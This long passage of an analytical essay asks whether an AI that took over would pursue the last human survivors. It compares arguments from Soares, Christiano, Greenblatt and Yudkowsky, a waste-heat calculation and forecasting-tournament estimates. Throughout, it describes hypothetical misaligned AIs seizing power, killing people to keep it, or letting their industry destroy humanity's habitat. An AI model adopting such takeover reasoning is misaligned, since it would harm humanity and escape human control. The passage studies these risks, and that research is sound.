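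Factories use more than four million industrial robots, but most stand in one place and repeat a narrow task. Ukraine alone built over a million small drones in 2024, most of them short-range and flown by human pilots. So machines that can look for people are more advanced than machines that can repair a power station, mine copper or make a replacement chip. An AI would need the second kind to outlast its maintainers, and those machines would have to be able to repair one another. Every country's power grid still needs human workers in 2026, so an AI that killed them now would probably lose most of its electricity within weeks.

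## Would an AI look for survivors, or kill them without looking?

An AI that could find every survivor might have no reason to do so. The objective of killing everyone is first on RAND's list of requirements, but an AI that wanted only to take power or build things would not need that objective. Such an AI could still cause extinction if its industry made the Earth unlivable.

### Reasons to hunt, and reasons not to bother

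Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the main motive for pursuit in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that people who have built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another. The new AI could rival the first, even though the people themselves might be helpless against the AI that had defeated them. Soares thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than watching all of them or protecting its infrastructure from whatever they built next.

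This is a good reason to disarm eight billion people, but a weaker one to track down the last few thousand. Building a rival AI takes chip factories, power stations and many specialists, and a thousand people on an island would have none of these. At the growth rate Rodriguez uses, 8,000 survivors would need about 1,400 years to reach eight billion again. In the meantime, an AI could photograph them from orbit every day and act only if it saw them rebuilding.

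An AI would have reason to hunt some survivors at once. The crew of a missile submarine could destroy data centres, and engineers near an intact chip factory might restart it within a few years. An uncontacted people in the Amazon could do neither. An AI that killed only the dangerous survivors would spare many of those best able to survive.

According to AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament raised a similar point. Many people already live in remote and harsh places, and an AI might not make the effort to kill them, because they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilization.

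Survivors would not be safe just because searching for them takes a lot of resources. An AI with millions of robots and millions of years ahead of it might willingly search to remove even a small risk. However, guarding people would take fewer resources. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with what the people themselves need. An AI with the resources to search the whole world could probably watch it instead.

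People are more dangerous to a weak AI than to a strong one, and a weak AI is also less able to find them. If its first attack left hundreds of millions alive, it would have to keep fighting. An AI therefore has the most reason to pursue survivors early in a takeover, when they are numerous and dangerous, and less reason as they become few and hard to find. This would not apply to an AI that wanted people dead for reasons other than self-protection, because it would value the last death as much as any other.

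### The price of letting people live

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, answered Soares in the comments. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but that Soares had explained badly why the figure was so high. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to expand more slowly to keep the Earth livable. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

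When so few resources are involved, even a very weak preference could decide what an AI does. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. Christiano observes that people spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. An AI might care to a similar degree about the civilization that made it. It might also dislike that civilization slightly, and a weak preference for killing people would be just as decisive.

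Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate of how likely it is that everyone would die within 300 years as a result of misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. His estimate appears in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

| How people might die after an AI takeover | Greenblatt's chance that it kills everyone |
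|---|---|
| The AI's industry expands and destroys what people need to live | 15% |
| The AI kills people to win power or to keep it | 5%, if industry has not already done so |
| The AI wants people dead, or changes them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% |
| All causes together | about 25% |

Pursuit could matter in the second and third rows, which make up well under half of the total. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die after a takeover, and he thinks the most common way for everyone to die is as a by-product of construction.

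In his reasoning about industry, he gives an AI about an 85% chance of having at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. It might fail because an impatient AI refuses to wait even a month, because several AIs in an industrial race each fear falling behind, or because an AI never gets around to such a minor task. Together these figures give about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then raises this estimate a little because some AIs might care much more or might not want rapid growth.

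Christiano also thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Taking a few extra days to spare people would barely matter to an AI that rules alone, but the delay might lose a war for an AI with rivals. This weakens the hope that rival AIs would protect people, since competition would also make sparing them riskier.

### Bargains

An AI with no feelings about humans might still spare them as part of a deal. MacAskill proposes arranging such deals in advance. In an interview with Wiblin, he suggests training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI might prefer a modest, certain payment to gambling on a takeover. After a successful takeover, though, people would have little left to offer and no way to enforce a contract.

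Greenblatt also considers stranger deals. The AI might one day meet aliens who would trade for living humans or punish whoever had killed them. It might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Soares says the version he has looked at closely seemed like "mumbojumbo". A reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly, for any of these reasons, at no more than 10% to 15%, mostly because of aliens. Greenblatt puts it at 85%, and nobody has evidence that could settle the disagreement.

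*Epistle to the Successor*, a letter written to a future AI, makes a simpler argument for restraint. An AI that intends to become much wiser should expect to learn things that change its mind, so it should avoid destroying the living world before it knows whether it will want that world. This is sensible advice for an AI that is unsure of its goals, but one that was sure of them would have less reason to wait.

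### Why cheapness may not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, argues against the idea that an AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that the Earth still got its sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would not give up even that much unless it wanted the Earth to have sunlight. He compares it to Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, for whom the same share of his wealth would be $77, and who does not send $77 to everyone who might like it.

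Yudkowsky also rejects the claim that trade would protect people. Economists have shown that a country can gain by trading with a neighbour that is worse at making everything, but that result assumes the neighbour continues to exist. If an AI could get more from people's land and sunlight than from their labour, it would do better to take them, much as people stopped feeding most working horses once they had cars.

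This answers anyone who argues only that keeping people alive would take few resources or that an AI would trade with them, but not Christiano, whose argument also assumes that the AI has a small preference for keeping people alive. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight reaching the Earth, would keep everyone's body running. He and Christiano agree that sparing people would take few resources, but disagree about whether an unaligned AI would want to.

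In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that cared slightly about humans probably would not help them, because it could care in countless ways and very few would do people any good. It might edit humans to suit its taste, grant foolish wishes until people ruined themselves, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as examples, not predictions. Several are horrible, but people survive in most of them, so they are better arguments that a future under AI would be bad than that humans would go extinct.

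Humans are the only intelligent species anyone can study. Christiano has pointed out that humans care a little about weaker creatures, although evolution was not optimizing for this. Soares replied that human kindness depends on accidents of our history, and that an AI's version would probably take another form. During that exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that an AI would keep people and alter them rather than kill them. Because evidence from one species is so limited, Christiano's 50% estimate seems easier to defend than near-certainty in either direction.

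### Would a cleverer AI want less?

Noah Smith, an economics writer, began *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025) by promising to explain why he was not very afraid that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes his main argument, that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could give itself a *bliss point*, an amount of everything beyond which it wanted no more. It would then not need all the world's land and energy. Smith sees the beginnings of this in rich societies, which increasingly spend on services instead of goods.

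An AI that wanted as many factories as possible would presumably refuse to become content with fewer, because it would judge a change to its goals by the goals it already had. Even if one AI did become content, it might not be the last one built. Yudkowsky remarks that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would call it a failure and build another. The evidence from rich societies is mixed, since world energy use still grew by an average of about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024.

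In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), Smith adds that an AI advanced enough to control the physical world would understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide, noting that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. But peace often depends on each side being able to help or hurt the other, and Smith compares a machine takeover to the European conquest of the Americas, in which the richer side did not leave the other in peace. By the time of this post, he was more worried about a person using AI to engineer viruses. That would be a fire-and-forget attack, with the usual difficulty of reaching isolated people.

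In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that superintelligence would bring a significant chance of extinction, but thinks developers might be able to make it humble and cautious. This would help only if they succeeded before an AI took control.

### Extinction without a search

AISafety.info accepts that an AI might ignore remote people but argues that they could die anyway. An AI in control of the world could build factories that build more factories, doubling its industry far faster than humans ever have. It might cover the Earth with data centres and power stations, capture all the Sun's energy or take the planet apart for materials. People in the way would die whether or not the AI knew they were there.

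The scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ends in much the same way. A fictional AI called Sable weakens humanity and gains control of the machines that people depend on. Its industry then makes the Earth unlivable. Soares summarised the idea on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends without caring about us, "we tend to die as a side effect".

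In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, this begins as an agency risk, because an AI directs the construction, but it kills as a habitat risk and needs no feedback about survivors. Intelligence matters because the AI uses it to build the factories and keep them running. A much less intelligent machine that could copy itself indefinitely, like Murphy's nanomachines, would be just as deadly to people in hiding.

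Land use would probably harm people first, since factories and mines would take farmland and forests. But this construction would spread unevenly, and an AI would have little reason to build on every mountain and small island. Changes to the air would reach further. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industry, which could ruin the climate, are a much more plausible danger than machines surrounding the Sun. Heat would reach everywhere too, and it is easier to calculate.

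### How much waste heat would be too much?

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth has to radiate that heat into space, and it can radiate more only by getting warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, turn this into a simple model. If *Q* is the waste heat in watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface, the average surface temperature in kelvins is

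*T* = 288 × (1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4)

Here 288 kelvins is today's average temperature, about 15°C, and 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, in watts per square metre. The formula uses a fourth root because a warm object's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature. At present *Q* is about 0.04, which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases trap nearly seventy times as much heat.

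The table shows how much energy use would have to grow to cause a given amount of warming, and how long that would take at three steady growth rates.

| Warming | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years if it doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 20 | 510 times | 315 | 45 | 9 |
| 12°C | 42 | 1,060 times | 352 | 50 | 10 |
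| 42°C | 172 | 4,300 times | 423 | 60 | 12 |
| 85°C | 432 | 10,800 times | 469 | 66 | 13 |

Balbi and Lingam take the first three levels of warming from earlier research. A rapid rise of 6°C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12°C, heat stress could make large regions uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals, and at about 42°C the planet could begin to lose its oceans. In the last row, the average surface temperature reaches the boiling point of water.

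Even 12°C of warming might not kill everyone. About fifty million years ago, the Earth was more than ten degrees warmer than today, and forests and mammals lived close to the poles. Moving there and learning to farm would be terribly hard, but some survivors might manage it. The warming would probably have to be well above 12°C, perhaps close to the 42°C row, to leave no habitable refuge in the open.

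The calculation assumes that all the energy comes from fuel on Earth, that the heat spreads evenly and that the atmosphere otherwise stays the same. It probably understates the warming. For the United States and western Europe, Balbi and Lingam's formula gave 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. But the oceans heat up slowly, so if energy use doubled every year, the temperature would lag behind the values in the table.

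### What would have to be true

Growth on this scale would need a new source of energy. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that an economy large enough to warm the Earth by 42°C would use up the world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium in about twelve weeks. But the deuterium in seawater would last more than five million years if the machines could fuse it. Reactors that made fuel from ordinary rock, or power beamed down from space, might also be enough.

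Solar panels on the ground would do less damage per unit of power, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat mainly by absorbing light the surface would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's equations, perfectly black panels would have to cover about a fifth of the planet, or some 70% of its land, to raise the temperature by 6°C, and farming would have ended across most of the world by then.

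The growth would also have to continue for a very long time by the standards of any industry. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if the world's energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth to boiling point in 67 years. AI's electricity use has recently grown at roughly that rate, but it is still a tiny share of the world's energy use. Starting the calculation from AI's electricity use alone would add about forty years. Nachtrieb and Smith also list several things that might slow growth first, including expensive power and more efficient computers.

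An AI would have its own reason to stop heating the Earth, since computers are harder to cool on a hot planet. It could also build in space, where there is far more sunlight and no atmosphere to overheat. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, favour moving AI's industry there, as does Noah Smith. This would relieve the Earth for a while. But as Soares points out, if the machines eventually enclosed the Sun, everyone on Earth would freeze unless the AI let some light through.

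Finally, the machines would have to maintain and copy themselves without people, which no machines can do in 2026. If they could, and their industry doubled every year, warming would rise from 1°C, which people might attribute to other causes, to 12°C in less than four years. An AI that started with only 1% of today's energy use would need about seven more doublings to reach any row of the table, which would give humanity only about seven more years.

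### Pursuer, habitat risk or ruler

People who say that AI could reach the last survivors may have different threats in mind. The argument was made for a pursuer, an AI that hunts people. It holds only if the AI still wants to find people who can no longer harm it, and can keep its machines running until it finds them.

An AI whose industry ruins the planet is a habitat risk. It may well be more likely than a pandemic to leave nobody alive, but not because it would search for survivors. Hiding would not help, and a sealed refuge would help only where the AI did not want to build. Comparing this threat with pandemics requires asking how large a machine economy could grow and whether anything would stop its growth.

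The AI might also rule the world and let people live. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that this is a likely outcome if superhuman AI arrives soon, with people keeping a small share of resources and perhaps living well on it. Premise 3 of the survivors argument could then be true and the conclusion false, because the AI would be able to find anyone but would not kill them. Most longtermists would still call such a loss of control an existential catastrophe.

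The same AI could act in all of these ways at different times. It might hunt armed resisters during the takeover, leave everyone else alone for a century and then need the land. Greenblatt's estimates imply a 75% chance that somebody is still alive 300 years after a takeover, but those people would survive only as long as the AI kept choosing to spare them.

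## How much of AI's higher rank in extinction estimates rests on this argument?

If AI ranks highest because it could reach the last survivors, forecasters should expect a catastrophe caused by AI to end in extinction more often than one caused by a pathogen or a nuclear war. Most published estimates give only one number for each threat, so they can't show whether forecasters expect this. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), forecasters estimated both the probability of a catastrophe and the probability of extinction for each threat.

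### Two questions about each threat

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead, and 80 were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risks in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, and the combined group argued again and submitted new forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would answer.

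A threat counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. To fall from eight billion to 5,000 by 2100, the population would have to shrink by an average of 60% every five years, so practically any extinction would also be a catastrophe. Dividing a forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by their estimate of the chance of catastrophe therefore gives approximately *e* in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula.

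The table does this with the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, the nuclear figures from the Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen figures from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Threat | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
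|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biology experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear war | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |

The superforecasters' answers fit the argument about survivors very well. They thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. AI's lead over nuclear war comes entirely from the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, kills everyone (the last column). Their extinction estimate for AI was also 38 times their estimate for engineered pathogens, because they thought an AI catastrophe was 2.7 times as likely to happen and, if it did, 14 times as likely to kill everyone.

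The experts' estimates fit this argument for nuclear war but not for engineered pathogens. The AI experts' estimate of extinction from AI is three times the biology experts' estimate for engineered pathogens only because the AI experts thought an AI catastrophe was four times as likely as the biology experts thought a pathogen catastrophe was. Given a catastrophe, the estimates imply that engineered pathogens are slightly more likely than AI to cause extinction.

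That 33% is the weakest number in the table. It comes from seven people, half of the fourteen biology experts who had answered the same questions before the tournament. The separate surveys about extinction from pathogens also did not ask for reasons. In a reply under the post that Williams co-wrote, the team said it expected its biology experts to be more worried about such risks than, for example, people at a conference on global health security. The experts' rows also describe three different groups, each judging its own subject, so comparing the rows would not reveal whether all the specialists exaggerate how completely their own threat could kill.

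### Why the ratios are only a rough guide

A median forecast for extinction and a median forecast for catastrophe may belong to different people. Suppose three forecasters give these answers:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | That forecaster's own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| B | 2% | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| C | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

The median estimate is 2% for the chance of catastrophe and 0.1% for the chance of extinction. The ratio of these medians is 5%, but that figure is not any individual's estimate.

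The real forecasts varied much more than this. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, calculated the yearly risk implied by each participant's forecast. Even without the highest and lowest 5%, the forecasts for AI correspond to chances of extinction by 2100 from about 1 in a million to 37%. For nuclear war, the range is from about 1 in 140,000 to 4%. These ranges exclude forecasts of exactly zero, which seven people gave for AI and ten for nuclear war.

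The ratios also change over time, even where they probably shouldn't. The superforecasters' medians for nuclear war give a ratio of 0.2% for the years to 2030 and 1.9% for the years to 2100. Arsenals may grow, but it is hard to see why a nuclear catastrophe would become nine times as likely to kill everyone. For AI, the ratio rises from 1% to 18%. More capable AI later in the century could explain that rise, but whatever raises the nuclear ratio may also account for some of it.

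The ratios also vary widely between subgroups. Among the sixteen superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers, the ratio for AI was about 5% instead of 18%. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction fell about tenfold between the first survey and the last, while their estimate for catastrophe stayed about the same. If they had kept their first answers, much of the gap between pathogens and AI in the last column would disappear.

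The wording of a question also affects estimates, at least among the public. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cites a survey in which people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because they knew the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on them. If the effect is larger for tiny probabilities than for moderate ones, it would distort these ratios.

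Most importantly for the argument about survivors, forecasters could give AI a high ratio without having pursuit in mind. In this tournament, a catastrophe could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to nearly all of it. A forecaster might expect an AI to hunt people down, expect its industry to ruin the planet, or think that an AI able to kill 10% could probably kill the rest in the same way. The forecasters' written reasons are a better guide to which of these they meant.

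### What the forecasters wrote about survivors

The teams' written arguments about AI often mention survivors, mostly as a reason to think extinction unlikely. One team reported that the most common objection to AI extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. On this view, even a hostile superintelligence would need enormous resources to track down enough of them, so it would have to be aiming specifically at extinction. Another team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted peoples alone, by its estimate about ten thousand people, would keep humanity above the threshold.

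Some forecasters also doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down every survivor. They thought that even an AI collecting raw materials would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for human bodies. One team compared people in such places to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose little or no threat to it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the case for higher forecasts includes several ways an AI could kill everyone: self-copying nanomachines, biological weapons, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has thought of. Some forecasters feared that an AI would use up what people need to live, cool the planet to suit its computers, or fight other AIs with humanity caught in between. The closest reply to the point about remote people was that a sufficiently advanced AI would invent something to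 deal with them. The summary does not include a patient search for survivors among the reasons for a higher forecast.

Forecasters argued that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly strike the northern hemisphere and that nobody would target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. They disagreed mainly about how severe nuclear winter would be. One team applied the same reasoning to disease, writing that the survival of a single uncontacted tribe could prevent human extinction even after an attack with the most extreme biological weapon.

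So the forecasters largely accepted premise 2, that a weapon released once leaves somebody alive, and many of them extended it to AI. Premise 3, that an intelligent adversary could find those people, played a much smaller part in their reasoning. This evidence is limited because some participants wrote a lot and others very little, and forecasters may not have written down what persuaded them.

### A second attempt to settle the disagreement

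The tournament was meant to bring people's views closer together, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion left both sides roughly where they had started. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people. Half, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical of the danger from AI, and the other half were experts worried about it.

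By the end of the study, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the median worried participant gave 20%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues name four main sources of the gap. One is whether killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The others are how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, and how well society will respond. The survivors argument is therefore only one of four main sources, and the study does not measure how much each contributes.

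Timing seems to matter a great deal. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years, and included a halving of the population or widespread misery as well as extinction, the groups nearly agreed, at 40% for the worried and 30% for the sceptics. Because that question changed both the period and the outcome, we can't tell which change narrowed the gap. A commenter on the study's announcement who otherwise shared the worried group's views thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Applying that ratio to the group's 20% would put extinction at about 4%.

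The worried group often started from a comparison with other species. When humans reached new continents, many of the large mammals there died out, and people worry that a more intelligent newcomer would do the same to us. The comparison partly supports pursuit, because humans did hunt those animals. But they hunted for food and didn't try to find every last animal. Large, slow-breeding animals disappeared, while rats and other small animals that nobody could keep track of did well. The precedent therefore supports extinction as a by-product more than extinction through a deliberate search.

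### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord's estimates probably did more than any others to establish AI as the top-ranked risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction as the tournament defined it.

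Ord's reasoning about AI hardly involves survivors. He gives roughly even odds that AI will outperform people at almost every task within the century, so his 1 in 10 estimate implies about a one in five chance of disaster if it does. He mainly worries that humans will lose control to systems whose goals they failed to get right. He writes that a takeover need not involve extinction, because people could survive but permanently lose the power to decide their own future. He doesn't divide the 1 in 10 between that outcome and extinction.

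His case for the danger from engineered pandemics draws heavily on laboratory accidents, past governments' weapons programmes and the spread of cheap biotechnology. This evidence is mostly about how likely a terrible release is, and much less about whether the pathogen would reach everyone.

Survivors matter far more to Ord's low figure for nuclear war. Even in a severe nuclear winter, he expects places such as New Zealand and south-eastern Australia to survive with much of their technology and institutions intact. This is an example of premise 2, and it helps to explain why he rates nuclear war a hundred times less dangerous than AI. But it lowers the estimate for nuclear war whether or not an AI would hunt survivors. Ord also rates AI three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, and removing pursuit from the AI estimate would close that gap only if pursuit accounted for two-thirds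 of the estimate.

In his 2024 essay *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. On AI, he wrote about the shift to language models, the race between companies and the new interest from governments. These developments all affect whether people lose control of AI, but they don't change the chance that someone on a remote island would survive afterwards.

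### Newer surveys

Larger surveys have mostly asked about outcomes too broad or too mild to test the argument. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. A respondent who expected permanent rule by machines could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

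An earlier survey in the same series shows why a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence. The median estimate for the chance of such an outcome was 5% from AI in general but 10% from humans failing to control AI, although the second danger is part of the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, and many answers were close to the medians.

*Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if things went on as usual. But a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, was enough to count as catastrophic. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, so estimates in a survey like this could rise for every kind of risk without anyone changing their mind about extinction.

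Public debate in 2026 has the same problem. People in the industry often quote their *p(doom)*, a personal guess at the chance that AI ends in disaster. As Axios explains, some mean literal extinction, while others also count the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of society. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given a figure of 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

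The tournament's forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and their answers depended heavily on how fast they expected AI to advance. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had given AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate to 1%, and the AI experts who answered raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Anyone who now expects such AI much sooner should probably treat the tournament's AI figures as too low, though faster progress mainly makes catastrophe more likely and is weaker evidence about who would survive it.

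The forecasting record so far also doesn't show whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall.

### If no AI could hunt survivors

If someone showed that no AI could find scattered people, the superforecasters' ranking would be the most vulnerable. If an AI catastrophe were no more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear one, their 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI would fall to about 0.04%, below their 0.074% for nuclear war. The AI experts' 3% would fall to about 0.8%, still above the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear war but slightly below the biology experts' 1% for engineered pathogens.

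Those are the largest changes one could reasonably expect, because they assume that pursuit explains the whole difference between AI and nuclear war. An AI that could not search for survivors might still kill them by overheating the planet. Many forecasters had also already lowered their estimates for AI because hunting people down looked so difficult. Proof of that difficulty would give them little reason to lower their estimates further, while proof that an AI could do it easily might lead them to raise their estimates by much more.

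Without this argument, Greenblatt's estimate of about 25% for everyone dying after a takeover would fall by less than half, since he attributes 15 percentage points to industry that destroys what people need. The drop would probably be small, because an AI that killed people to win power would reach most of them without a search. The worried group's 20% in the 2023 study might barely change either. The study's definition of existential catastrophe includes a population that stays below a million for a million years, so an AI that left a few bands of survivors and never let them recover would still count.

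If this argument failed, Ord's 1 in 10 would need little revision, and neither would any *p(doom)* that is mainly about losing control. The RAND team gave no probability. Murphy's ranking of AI above pandemics would lose its main support. So would the ending of AI 2027, because the drones would miss the preppers and the submarine crews, and humanity would lose control of the world but not go extinct.
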